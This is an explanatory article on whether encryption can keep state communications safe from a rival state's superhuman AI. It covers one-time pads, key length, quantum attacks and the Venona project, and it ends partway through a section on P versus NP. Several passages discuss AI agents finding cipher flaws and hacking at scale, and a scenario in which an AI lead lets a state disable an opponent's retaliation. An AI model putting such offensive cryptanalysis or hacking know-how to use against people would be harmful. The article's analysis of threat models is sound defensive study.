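# Can strong cryptography protect state communications from a superhuman AI?

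## What state encryption does, and the argument that it defeats any intelligence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Governments have used it for centuries to send orders, reports and negotiating instructions across territory and networks they do not control. With modern encryption, the sender and recipient each do a small calculation, while an eavesdropper without the key would have to do one too large for any computer to finish. Some strategists conclude that even a rival state whose AI surpassed every human codebreaker, hacker and intelligence analyst could not read encrypted messages, because no amount of intelligence would make that calculation feasible. The question has become more pressing since AI systems began finding new attacks on ciphers in 2026.

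### How a cable stays secret

Suppose an ambassador learns that the host government will accept a smaller fishing quota than it demands in public, and reports this to the foreign ministry in a diplomatic cable before talks resume. The cable's readable text is the plaintext. A device in the embassy combines it with a key, a long random number, to produce the ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone who intercepts it. Cryptographers write this as C = E_K(P), where P is the plaintext, E_K is encryption under key K, and C is the ciphertext. The ministry uses the same key to reverse the operation and recover P.

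Designers still judge such systems by a principle that the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume that the rival has read the manual, owns an identical machine and holds a copy of C, and lacks only K. A state that follows the principle can publish its ciphers and invite people to attack them, and if a key leaks, it can replace the key without rebuilding the system.

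The embassy and the ministry first need to share a key, and they may have only a tapped line between them. Public-key cryptography solves that problem. The ministry's computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the building and a public key that anyone may see. Under ML-KEM, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, the embassy's device uses the public key and fresh randomness to produce a new 256-bit key and a capsule of about a kilobyte and a half. The embassy sends the capsule to the ministry, whose computer opens it with the private key and obtains the same 256-bit key. An eavesdropper sees the public key and the capsule, but would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to find the shared key.

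Public-key methods are slow and bulky, so a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use one secret key, encrypts the text itself. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, calls it the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES scrambles text in blocks of 16 bytes, applying the same round of substitution and mixing to each block ten times with a 128-bit key and fourteen times with a 256-bit key.

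Encryption keeps others from reading the cable, but it doesn't show the ministry that the ambassador wrote it. The embassy's device therefore computes a digital signature from the text and its private signing key, and the ministry checks the signature against the embassy's public key, which a courier delivered beforehand. If someone has changed a word or signed with a different key, the check fails.

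Cryptographers distinguish between these two protections. Confidentiality means that only the intended recipients can read a message. Authenticity means that the message came from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. A rival learns the quota if it defeats confidentiality, and can send the ministry a cable with a false quota if it defeats authenticity.

Public-key methods rely on different mathematical problems. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve methods rely on arithmetic with points on a curve, where adding a point to itself many times is easy but working out how many times it was added is hard. A quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles, could solve both problems efficiently if anyone built one large enough.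 AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts that Peter Shor found the quantum method for factoring in 1994. ML-KEM therefore uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location appears to be hard even for a quantum computer.

Two parties who can meet do not need public-key methods. They can exchange a symmetric key in person, much as a phone company stores a secret on a SIM card before issuing it. They can even exchange a one-time pad, a random key as long as all the messages it will protect combined.

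### The channels states use

A government sends its secrets over several quite different systems, and the same cipher can sit inside all of them.

Classified networks connect ministries, military commands and intelligence agencies. The US military's SIPRNet, for example, carries material classified up to Secret. These networks keep their computers separate from the public internet, but traffic between sites often crosses ordinary commercial fibre, so a device at the edge of each site encrypts everything that leaves. The networks have many users, and much of what they carry stays sensitive for decades.

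Nuclear command links carry short orders from very few senders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Authenticity matters at least as much as confidentiality, since a forged launch order would do more harm than an overheard one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are off the network, so nobody can hack them directly. They consider whether an AI could instead attack the systems that transmit the orders.

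An embassy sends its messages from a foreign capital, where the host state can record all the traffic, watch the building from a flat across the road and employ the cleaner as a spy. A cable may need to stay secret for a week if it sets out a negotiating position, or for thirty years if it names an informant whose life depends on secrecy.

Officials also use ordinary phones and cloud email, because they are quick and everyone they need to reach already has them. A messaging app such as Signal builds a shared key from the two users' public keys, so they don't need to trust the company that runs it. With most commercial email, encryption protects the link between the phone and the provider, but the provider's servers can usually read what they store.

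### The adversary

The opponent in this argument is a rival state with an AI that outperforms the best human cryptanalysts (people who break ciphers by attacking their mathematics), hackers and intelligence analysts, but is still bound by the laws of physics.

A superhuman AI may find a method of attack that no human has thought of, and any key length chosen with only known methods in mind would then be too short. It also works faster than people do and can put very many copies of itself on one problem. Goldstein and Salib imagine a country throwing "100 million Alan Turings" at its adversaries' cyber defences. Far fewer people work on cryptography. From the roughly 2,300 papers that researchers submitted to the field's main archive in 2025, AI Frontiers infers a community of a few thousand, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work. Copies of an AI are also cheap.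 Anthropic reported that finding one attack in 2026 took its agents about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The qualities that help in mathematics also help with breaking into computers. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI agents become useful to an attacker once they excel in any one of "speed, scale, scope, or sophistication", and he expects them to excel eventually in all four. A generation of programmers learned cryptography from his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and his writing recurs throughout this debate.

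The rival also has a large but finite amount of computing hardware. Each guess at a key takes chip time and energy, and a state's energy supply is limited even if it builds more power stations. Intelligence does not automatically give the rival physical access either. To read a screen in a locked room, it needs a person, a drone or a doctored component in or near that room. A rival state has spies and can bribe suppliers, and a superhuman AI would presumably choose its targets well, but each such operation takes days or months and may end in an arrest. Goldstein and Salib warn against overlooking such limits. They write that the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume an AI so powerful that nothing is too difficult for it.

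### The argument in six steps

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Encryption contributes to deterrence by denial if a rival expects to learn nothing useful from intercepted messages and so sees less to gain from spying, or from a confrontation that those messages would have helped it win.

Strategists care about this because they fear what a lead in AI might bring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a "Decisive Strategic Advantage" through new weapons of mass destruction and cyberwarfare that might disable an opponent's ability to strike back. Such an attack would be far easier to plan if the attacker knew the victim's orders and submarine positions. In *Promoting Stability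 on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation wants states to answer a rival's AI progress with resilience instead of threats to sabotage it. The list of measures includes "a radically higher degree of cybersecurity" but does not single out encryption.

1. No feasible computation recovers the message without the key.
2. If a cipher did fail, the defender would learn of it in time.
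3. The defender can replace a failed cipher before the secrets behind it lose their value.
4. Software and hardware carry out the mathematics faithfully.
5. Keys and plaintext stay in the right hands.
6. Unread messages deny the rival something worth having.

*The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes the arithmetic behind step 1. Adding one bit to a key gives the defender almost no extra work but doubles the attacker's. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so moving from 128 bits to 256 multiplies the work of trying them all by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. The defender can offset a millionfold increase in a rival's computers by adding about twenty bits. Step 1 also includes the claim that no method better than trying keys reduces the work to an amount a state could manage.

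Steps 2 and 3 matter only if step 1 fails for a cipher, in which case they limit the loss. The defender might learn of a break from published research, from its own AI's attempts on its ciphers, or from a rival that acts as if it has read the messages. Replacing the cipher then depends on crypto-agility, the ability to swap one cipher for another quickly across a whole system. Speed matters because a rival can "harvest now, decrypt later", recording ciphertext today and keeping it until a break exists. A new cipher can't protect messages already recorded under the old one, so the defender has to switch while most of what it wants to hide is still unsent, or else count on the recorded secrets losing their value by the time they are decrypted.

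Step 4 moves the argument from mathematics to engineering. Schneier describes the gap between them with the phrase "math has no agency", meaning that someone has to write the cipher in software, put that software inside a larger system, run it on hardware, connect it to a network and configure it. Difficulties can enter at each stage, and step 4 claims that a careful state can complete them all without an error that a superhuman hacker could use. *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) gives the best-known reason for thinking so. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects the endgame of cybersecurity to be "very defense-favoring", because developers with capable AI of their own will find the bugs, or prove their absence, before they release the code. This argument assumes that the defender has good tools too. Buterin concedes that, in the short term, a superintelligent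 bug-finder that only the attacker possessed would find many bugs.

Step 5 covers the endpoints, the device or person at either end of the link, where the message is readable. The ambassador's cable is in plaintext on a screen in the embassy and on a desk in the ministry, and a chip in each building holds the key. Anyone who copies the text or the key at either end doesn't need to attack the cipher.

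The last step, step 6, draws a strategic conclusion from the technical result. It is the claim that a rival unable to read the cables misses enough valuable information, such as the real quota, the timing of an operation or the patrol area of a submarine, to change what it can do. The rival would still know that the embassy sent a cable on Saturday night, how long it was and where it went, and its analysts could still work on speeches, satellite pictures and trade figures.

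### Who has argued that mathematics defeats power

The idea predates the worry about AI and began as an argument for individuals against states. *Cypherpunks* (Assange, 2012) gives the most sweeping version. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, wrote that "the universe believes in encryption", meaning that scrambling information is easier than unscrambling it. He considered this a fact about the physical world, like the atomic scientists' discovery that a bomb was possible. He concluded that one person can keep a secret from the strongest superpower, because "no amount of coercive force will ever solve a math problem."

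Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just disclosed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA), took a more guarded position in an online interview on 17 June 2013. *Just sayin*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, reproduces the exchange. Asked by a reader whether encrypting email was any use against the agency, Snowden answered, "Encryption works," and said that strong, properly implemented systems are "one of the few things that you can rely on". He then said that endpoint security was "so terrifically weak" that the NSA could often find a way around the encryption. *9 Things We Learned About Edward Snowden During His Live Q&A*, from BuzzFeed News, excerpts a later session in which he said that no amount of cryptography protects a person whose keys or unencrypted text someone can steal. Snowden's answers include both step 1 and step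 5 of the argument, and the condition that connects them.

Schneier spent two weeks that summer reading hundreds of the leaked documents with the *Guardian*. In *How to Remain Secure Against the NSA* (2013), he reported that the agency dealt with encrypted data mostly by weakening products and stealing keys, and much less through secret mathematical breakthroughs. He advised readers to "trust the math", to prefer symmetric ciphers to public-key ones, and to keep anything really important on a computer that had never been connected to the internet. In a companion essay, *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013), he predicted that whatever techniques the agency had, the mathematics would "still be the most secure part of any encryption system".

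Schneier's reasoning in 2013 was partly economic. Schneier argued that the NSA was "not magical". It could tap cables in bulk, but each attack on an individual computer cost it money and risked discovery, so it chose its targets sparingly. An AI that hacks cheaply would affect that calculation. In June 2026 Schneier wrote that AI had shown a superhuman ability to find and exploit software flaws, and that it was changing cybersecurity but not advancing cryptography. Anthropic published its agents' attacks on ciphers eight weeks later.

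Several writers have applied the idea to advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state the general principle that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." They aim to control AI by demanding mathematical proofs of safety, and they count cryptosystems and encrypted messaging among the things people have yet to secure this way. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) applied the principle to "a human using superintelligence against you", which is close to the case of a rival state considered here.

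Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* makes the same argument using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how many steps a problem requires. It argues that "hardness" has a definition from which theorems can be proved, while "intelligence" does not, and that results about hard problems hold however smart a superintelligent machine is. It uses cryptography as its model for building a barrier out of such problems. RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* treats defence against a superintelligence as a branch of security engineering. It starts from building blocks grounded in physics or mathematics, adds the protocols that combine them and the practices that keep them usable, and examines exactly what the attacker can do at each level.

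Working cryptographers have tended to state the claim conditionally. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), a thread on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, Bas Westerbaan acknowledged that the field had misjudged problems before because it had missed some trick. But Westerbaan added that a given problem may not have a much faster solution, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference". Thomas Braun replied that an AI able to break human ciphers might also supply new ones that only brute-force search could defeat.

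An online exchange from about 2016, kept on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, applies the idea most directly to protected messages. A complexity theorist writing as lazygraduatestudent argued that, on plausible assumptions, people could use cryptography to stop a superintelligence from reading their communications. Gwern granted that an AI could not find an AES key by brute force, but asked what would stop it from sending a drone to the house to pick up the sound of the keyboard or the computer's emissions. In reply, the theorist imagined replacing the computers with two new devices that contain only a text editor and RSA and are joined by a wire. An eavesdropper would then have to break RSA or physically reach one of the devices, and the theorist said that people know how to guard a device. Gwern replied that people also know to buy low and sell high on Wall Street, implying that knowing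 what to do does not mean being able to do it.

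## One-time pads: secrecy that no computation can break

Step 1 of the argument is that no feasible computation can recover a message without its key. This has been proven for one cipher, the one-time pad, even against a rival with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this kind of security information-theoretic, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message.

### Why every message remains possible

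A one-time pad is a string of random bits at least as long as the message. The sender and recipient hold the only two copies. The sender combines each bit of the plaintext with the next bit of the pad using a rule called XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The recipient applies the same rule to the resulting ciphertext and the same pad bits to recover the plaintext. Neither uses those pad bits again.

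Suppose the quota in the ambassador's cable is 90 thousand tonnes, against a public demand of 120 thousand. In eight bits, 90 is 01011010. If the next eight bits of the pad are 11001101, the embassy sends 10010111. An eavesdropper can try all 256 possible pads, but they produce every number from 0 to 255 exactly once. Three of them look like this:

| Quota (thousand tonnes) | Plaintext | Pad that gives ciphertext 10010111 |
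|---|---|---|
| 40 | 00101000 | 10111111 |
| 90 | 01011010 | 11001101 |
| 120 | 01111000 | 11101111 |

All three pads were equally likely, so the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no reason to think one quota is more likely than another. The eavesdropper may think 40 is implausible, but they had the same reasons to think so before intercepting the cable.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made this precise in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, in a preface to Shannon's work (Diffie, 2015), traces it to a confidential report that Shannon wrote in 1945. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every plaintext p and ciphertext c,

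Pr[P = p | C = c] = Pr[P = p].

The right side is the probability an eavesdropper assigns to p before seeing any ciphertext, and the left side is the probability they assign to it after seeing c.

The proof for a random n-bit pad is short. A plaintext p produces the ciphertext c only if the pad equals p XOR c, which has probability 2^-n. This is the same for every p, so the overall probability of c is also 2^-n. Bayes' rule then gives Pr[P = p | C = c] = Pr[P = p] × 2^-n / 2^-n = Pr[P = p]. The proof assumes no limit on computing power, so it still holds against a better algorithm or a quantum computer.

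Shannon also showed that no cleverer cipher achieves perfect secrecy with a short key. He measured uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify an unknown value. Under perfect secrecy, seeing the ciphertext leaves the uncertainty about the plaintext unchanged, so H(P | C) = H(P). But anyone with both C and K can decrypt, so an eavesdropper who has C can't be more uncertain about P than about K. Therefore

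H(P) = H(P | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ H(K),

and the key must carry at least as much uncertainty as the message.

A 10-kilobyte cable has 80,000 bits, but a 256-bit key allows only 2^256 ways to decrypt it. Nearly all of them give gibberish, so a hypothetical computer that tried every key could pick out the real text. AES and other ciphers with short keys therefore rely on computational security, the expectation that nobody can do that much computation.

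### Stopping forgery

Perfect secrecy does not stop a rival from changing the cable. The host government knows its own bottom line and may guess that the cable contains it. In binary, 90 and 120 differ only in the third and seventh bits. The host can flip those two bits of the ciphertext on its way out of the country without knowing the pad. The ministry then decrypts the result as 120 and concludes that the public demand was sincere.

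Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a remedy in 1981 that is also unconditional. The embassy and the ministry share a secret random number a, which they can keep for many messages, and take a fresh random number b from the pad for each one. The embassy divides the message into L blocks, treats each block as a number m, and attaches a tag:

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_L a^L + b (mod p).

Here p is a large prime that need not be secret, and "mod p" means keeping the remainder after division by p. The ministry repeats the calculation and rejects the cable if its result differs from the tag.

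Since b is random and is used only once, the tag reveals nothing about a. A forger who substitutes another text of the same length has to guess how the tag should change, and the guess is right only if a is a root of a particular polynomial of degree at most L. Such a polynomial has at most L roots among the p possible values, so a forgery succeeds with probability at most L/p. A 10-kilobyte cable has 625 blocks of 16 bytes, so with p just above 2^128, the forger's chance is below one in 10^35, however intelligent the forger is. Each cable uses only about 16 extra bytes of pad.

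### Making, carrying and destroying pads

Storage used to be the obvious obstacle, but it no longer is. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds enough pad for 100 million cables of 10 kilobytes. An embassy exchanging 1,000 cables a day would take about 270 years to use it up. Video uses up the pad much faster. At 2 megabits a second, the same drive lasts about 1,100 hours, or four and a half months of eight-hour days.

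The bits have to come from a physical random process. If a program expands a short seed into a terabyte, the pad has no more entropy than the seed, and Shannon's bound rules out perfect secrecy. Small flaws do less harm. If a generator produced independent bits that were ones 51% of the time, a 10-kilobyte cable would leak at most about 23 bits. In *Quantum networking technologies*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acknowledges that conventional generators are not perfectly random but says that engineers know how to measure and correct the flaws. It adds that quantum generators could in theory work much faster. Speed matters because a generator producing one megabit a second would need three months to fill the drive.

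A courier then carries a copy to each end. Every pair of correspondents needs its own pad, because any third post with a copy could read their messages. A ministry with 200 embassies needs 200 pads if the embassies write only to the capital, and 20,100 if every post can write to every other.

Both ends must track which bits they have used and destroy them, because anyone who later stole the pad could decrypt every recorded cable it had protected. Clerks could burn paper tape. For solid-state drives, shredding is safer than erasing, because the drive's controller may keep old copies in memory cells that the computer can't reach.

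### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took about 12 hours to receive, decode and translate a 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a teleprinter link the following year, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, and encrypted it with Norwegian machines that combined each message with a tape of random characters. Because the secrecy depended entirely on the tape, neither government had to show the other a cipher of its own.

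The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that established the link required each government to prepare the tapes for the messages it would send. Couriers took them to its embassy in the other capital, and the embassy delivered them to the terminal there. The traffic was light. An article in Cryptolog, an internal NSA journal, gave the speed in 1983 as 66 words a minute. At that speed, a teleprinter running nonstop for a year would use about 200 million characters of tape. Technicians at the satellite station in Maryland kept the signal running but could not read the messages, because only the terminals had decryption devices.

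The two sides added fax machines under the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (US Department of State, 1984). A microprocessor combined each fax with random data from a floppy disk. At 4,800 bits a second, a 360-kilobyte disk, then a common size, would have lasted ten minutes. The teleprinters shut down in 1988, and in 2008 the hotline moved to secure email.

### Venona

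The Soviet Union also used pads for its diplomatic and intelligence cables in the 1940s. Clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from the pad. As German armies approached Moscow, the organisation that made the pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to the NSA's overview *VENONA* in Cryptologic Almanac. It sent the duplicates to users far apart, and Hatch (2022) notes in *Venona* that none of those users could see that anything was wrong.

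Using a page twice is dangerous because the pad cancels out. Suppose the embassy encrypts a second number, 100, with the same eight bits it used for 90. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 00111110, which is also the XOR of 90 and 100. If the second number later appears in a newspaper, the eavesdropper can calculate the first. With longer texts, analysts can guess a likely word in one message and check whether it produces readable text in the other.

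US Army codebreakers started on the cables in February 1943, in a project later named Venona, and found signs of reuse that autumn. Even with two messages enciphered on the same pad page, they could not be sure of success, and Hatch describes them developing new statistical methods. They then had to reconstruct a codebook they had never seen. In 1946, the linguist Meredith Gardner began reading parts of KGB messages from two years earlier.

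How much the codebreakers could read depended on how many pad pages the Soviets had duplicated. NSA's *Venona Story* puts the readable share of KGB messages from New York to Moscow at 1.8% for 1942, when duplicates were rare, 15% for 1943 and 49% for 1944. For the KGB's Washington office in 1945, it was 1.5%. By the time the project closed in 1980, the codebreakers had read parts of more than 2,900 telegrams (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996), out of many thousands. These partial readings helped expose Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had spied for Moscow. The KGB learned of the project from its own agents, but it could not take back cables that the Americans had already copied.

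The translations still have gaps labelled "unrecoverable". In those passages the Soviets had used the pad properly, and very able codebreakers failed to read them in 37 years of work. A superhuman AI with the same archive would do no better with these gaps, though it might well fill others where duplicate pad pages exist.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) aims to replace the courier with a transmission that reveals eavesdropping. In the most common protocol, BB84, the sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, choosing at random between two kinds of polarisation, upright and diagonal, for each one. The receiver also chooses at random which kind to measure. The two then announce their choices, but not the bits, and keep only the bits where their choices matched. An eavesdropper also has to guess which kind to measure, and measuring the wrong kind disturbs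 the particle. Someone who measured and re-sent every particle would introduce errors into about a quarter of the bits kept. The parties compare a sample, abandon the key if they find too many errors, and otherwise shorten it to remove whatever an eavesdropper could have learned.

This produces a key, which the parties still have to use to encrypt their messages. If they use it as a one-time pad, the message has information-theoretic security, but the link must generate key as fast as they send text. If they use it in AES, the message's secrecy again depends on AES.

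The NSA published its objections to quantum key distribution (QKD) in October 2020, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSA Says Quantum Key Distribution Are Currently Impractical for Protecting National Security* (2020), and still keeps them on its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* page. QKD does not show who is at the other end of the link, so the parties need public-key signatures or a key they already share. QKD also requires special equipment and often relay stations, whose staff could steal keys. Researchers have attacked commercial systems through hardware flaws, and an adversary can disable a link by disturbing it. The agency considers post-quantum cryptography, which runs on existing computers, cheaper and easier to maintain. It does not support QKD for national security systems unless someone overcomes these limitations.

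The NCSC reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 and said it would not support QKD for government or military use. It accepted that QKD with pre-shared authentication keys can work in some controlled environments, but considered those keys too hard to distribute and manage at scale.

Renner and Wolf (2023), two physicists at ETH Zurich, answered the NSA point by point in *The debate over QKD*. They wrote that every system needs some way to identify the other party, and that a small shared secret is enough to do so with information-theoretic security. Even if the parties use public-key signatures, an attacker has to forge one during the key exchange, so recording the traffic and breaking the signature years later reveals nothing. They also disputed the claim that the risks of post-quantum cryptography are better understood. NIST had kept one candidate, SIKE, under consideration in 2022,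 and within months an attack running on a single processor core broke it.

Renner and Wolf conceded that the hardware was still immature. They expected quantum repeaters, which nobody had yet built in working form, to remove the need for trusted relays, and they expected later designs to tolerate flawed devices. Progress since then has been modest. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), which the UK government commissioned, drew on interviews with 38 specialists and found QKD only in research, testbeds and pilots. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, allows in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* that QKD may add a layer of defence on a few point-to-point links.

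The agencies were mainly comparing ways to resist quantum computers. Renner and Wolf's distrust of hardness assumptions matters more against an AI that might discover new mathematics, but it is a better argument for pads than for QKD. A superhuman hacker would look for weaknesses first in QKD's detectors and relay stations. If a courier has to bring the two sites a shared secret anyway, the courier can also bring a terabyte of pad.

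### Which state channels could use pads

Nuclear orders are short enough for one-time pads, and a submarine can load its pad before leaving port. Broadcasting to a whole fleet is harder. If every boat has the same pad and authentication key, an enemy who captures one boat can read orders to the others and forge new ones. Giving each boat its own pad and key avoids this. Headquarters then has to encrypt each order once per boat, but that is little work for a message of a few dozen bytes.

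Embassy cables also suit one-time pads. Diplomatic couriers already travel between the ministry and its posts, and one delivery of key could cover decades of text. An embassy could also hold some video meetings this way if it tracked the hours.

The main links of a classified network carry too much traffic for one-time pads. At 10 gigabits a second, a single fibre would use up a terabyte of pad in about 13 minutes. A ministry could still reserve pads for its most sensitive files and encrypt the rest of its traffic with AES.

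Officials' phones and cloud email are the worst candidates for one-time pads. Two colleagues could load a pad onto their phones when they meet. But an official who needs to call a foreign counterpart for the first time tonight shares no pad with that person and has no time to send one by courier. That call has to rely on public-key cryptography.

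## Key length and hard problems: what is proved and what is assumed

Most state traffic can't use one-time pads, so it relies on ciphers with keys of a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Given enough time, a rival could break any of them by trying every key. We can calculate how long that would take, and for a 256-bit key it is far beyond any machine. Step 1 of the argument also requires that no faster attack exists, and nobody has proved that for any cipher in common use.

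### Trying every key

If every cable from the embassy opens with the same header, a rival that knows the header can decrypt the start of a stolen cable with one key after another until the header appears.

If the rival could test 10^24 keys a second, it would be guessing about a thousand times as fast as the whole Bitcoin network did in 2025. That network's machines do little except repeat one scrambling calculation.

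| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 microseconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 seconds |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 165 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 million years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.7 × 10^45 years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. The first row is the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one of its keys in 56 hours.

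The rival can succeed sooner if it doesn't mind which cable it reads. Suppose it holds a million cables, each encrypted with its own 128-bit key, and all of them start with the same header, encrypted in the same way. It can encrypt the header with a trial key and look for the result among all million ciphertexts at once. It should find its first match about a million times sooner, after roughly ten years. Mixing a fresh random value into each message prevents this. A 256-bit key also protects the cables, because finding the first match would still take more than 10^39 years.

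### Energy and quantum computers

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A machine that erased only one bit per key would need about 3.3 × 10^56 joules to try all 2^256 keys. The sun puts out 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. Cooling the machine to the temperature of deep space would shorten that by a factor of about 110.

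For 2^128 keys, the same physical minimum is only about 270 terawatt-hours, a little less than Britain's yearly electricity use. A 128-bit key is therefore safe from search only because current chips use far more energy than that minimum. Good Bitcoin-mining chips use around 10^-11 joules per guess, and at that rate the search would need all the world's electricity for some 30 million years. An AI that designed much better chips could close part of the gap.

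A computer can also get around Landauer's floor. In 1973 Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, meaning steps it can undo, and so erase almost no information. A reversible machine could in principle use far less energy on each key by running more slowly, but it would still have to go through the keys. If each of the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms tested a billion keys a second, trying all 2^256 would take more than 30 billion years, over twice the age of the universe.

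Quantum computers can find a key in fewer steps by using Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm. It starts with a combination of all N keys in which each key has an "amplitude" of 1/√N. The square of an amplitude is the chance that a measurement gives that key. Each round runs the cipher once on the whole combination and raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/√N at first, so it takes on the order of √N rounds to bring that amplitude close to 1. For a 256-bit key, √N is 2^128, so Grover's algorithm halves the effective key length. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do substantially better if it only runs the cipher on keys and uses the results, without using the cipher's internal structure.

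Treating a quantum search as if it halved the key length still overstates the danger, because the search's rounds must run one after another. At one microsecond a round, which is very fast for a quantum computer running the whole of AES, finding a 128-bit key would take about 460,000 years. Dividing the keys among a million such machines would cut the time only a thousandfold, to about 460 years, because the number of rounds each machine needs is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches.

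### Shortcuts

A long key does not by itself make a cipher secure. Newspaper cryptograms replace each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. There are about 4 × 10^26 such alphabets, or 2^88, but people easily solve the puzzles by hand, looking for common letters and short words.

A cipher can also fail because its equations are too simple. If AES only shuffled bits and XORed them together, each bit of ciphertext would be a sum of key bits and bits of known text. A rival who knew enough of the text could solve those equations for a 256-bit key in about 256³, or 17 million, steps. To prevent this, AES includes a substitution in every round that no such equation describes. In 2011 three cryptographers found an attack on the full 128-bit version that is about four times faster than trying every key, and no theorem rules out a faster one.

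Public-key methods have always had to allow for attacks faster than trying every key, because an attacker can work from the public key. P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, has 256-bit keys because a method from 1978 can find a private key in about 2^128 steps. RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits for similar protection.

Cryptographers describe what they need as a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. More exactly, a function f is one-way if, for a random n-bit input x and every efficient algorithm A,

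Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] is negligible.

"Efficient" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and "negligible" means the probability shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, not just x. Encrypting a known header is a natural candidate for f, with the key as its input. Researchers have proved that one-way functions are enough to build symmetric ciphers and digital signatures. They have also proved that neither can exist without one-way functions, except for ciphers like the one-time pad whose keys are as long as their messages.

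A problem has worst-case hardness if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, and average-case hardness if every efficient algorithm fails on typical ones. Encryption needs average-case hardness, because a device picks its keys at random and the user cannot tell whether a given key yields a hard instance.

Cryptographers connect a cipher to a hard problem with a reduction, a procedure that turns any method of breaking the cipher into a method of solving the problem. Michael Rabin published a simple example in 1979. In his scheme, the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. To read the message, an eavesdropper has to find a square root of that remainder.

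Suppose a machine could find such roots for N = 77. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Given 23, the machine returns 45, whose square, 2,025, leaves the same remainder. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the machine's answer has helped to factor 77. There are four possible roots, and the machine's answer can't depend on which one the questioner started from, so the method works about half the time. Reading Rabin's messages by finding such roots is therefore as hard as factoring, but the reduction doesn't establish how hard factoring is.

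Lattice problems have an unusually strong kind of reduction. Miklós Ajtai in 1996 and Oded Regev in 2005 showed that anyone who could solve random instances of certain lattice problems could also solve the hardest instances of others. But these reductions lose so much efficiency that they guarantee almost nothing at the key sizes ML-KEM uses.

A scheme can also be broken without anyone solving the hard problem it relies on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents attack published constructions and confirmed failures in eight. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which its owner could open to show any message. In all eight, the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem.

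### Why nobody has proved a cipher secure

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding a cipher's key is an NP problem because a computer can test a guessed key quickly. If P equalled NP, every cipher with short keys would have an efficient attack, at least in the sense that the number of steps would grow slowly as keys got longer.

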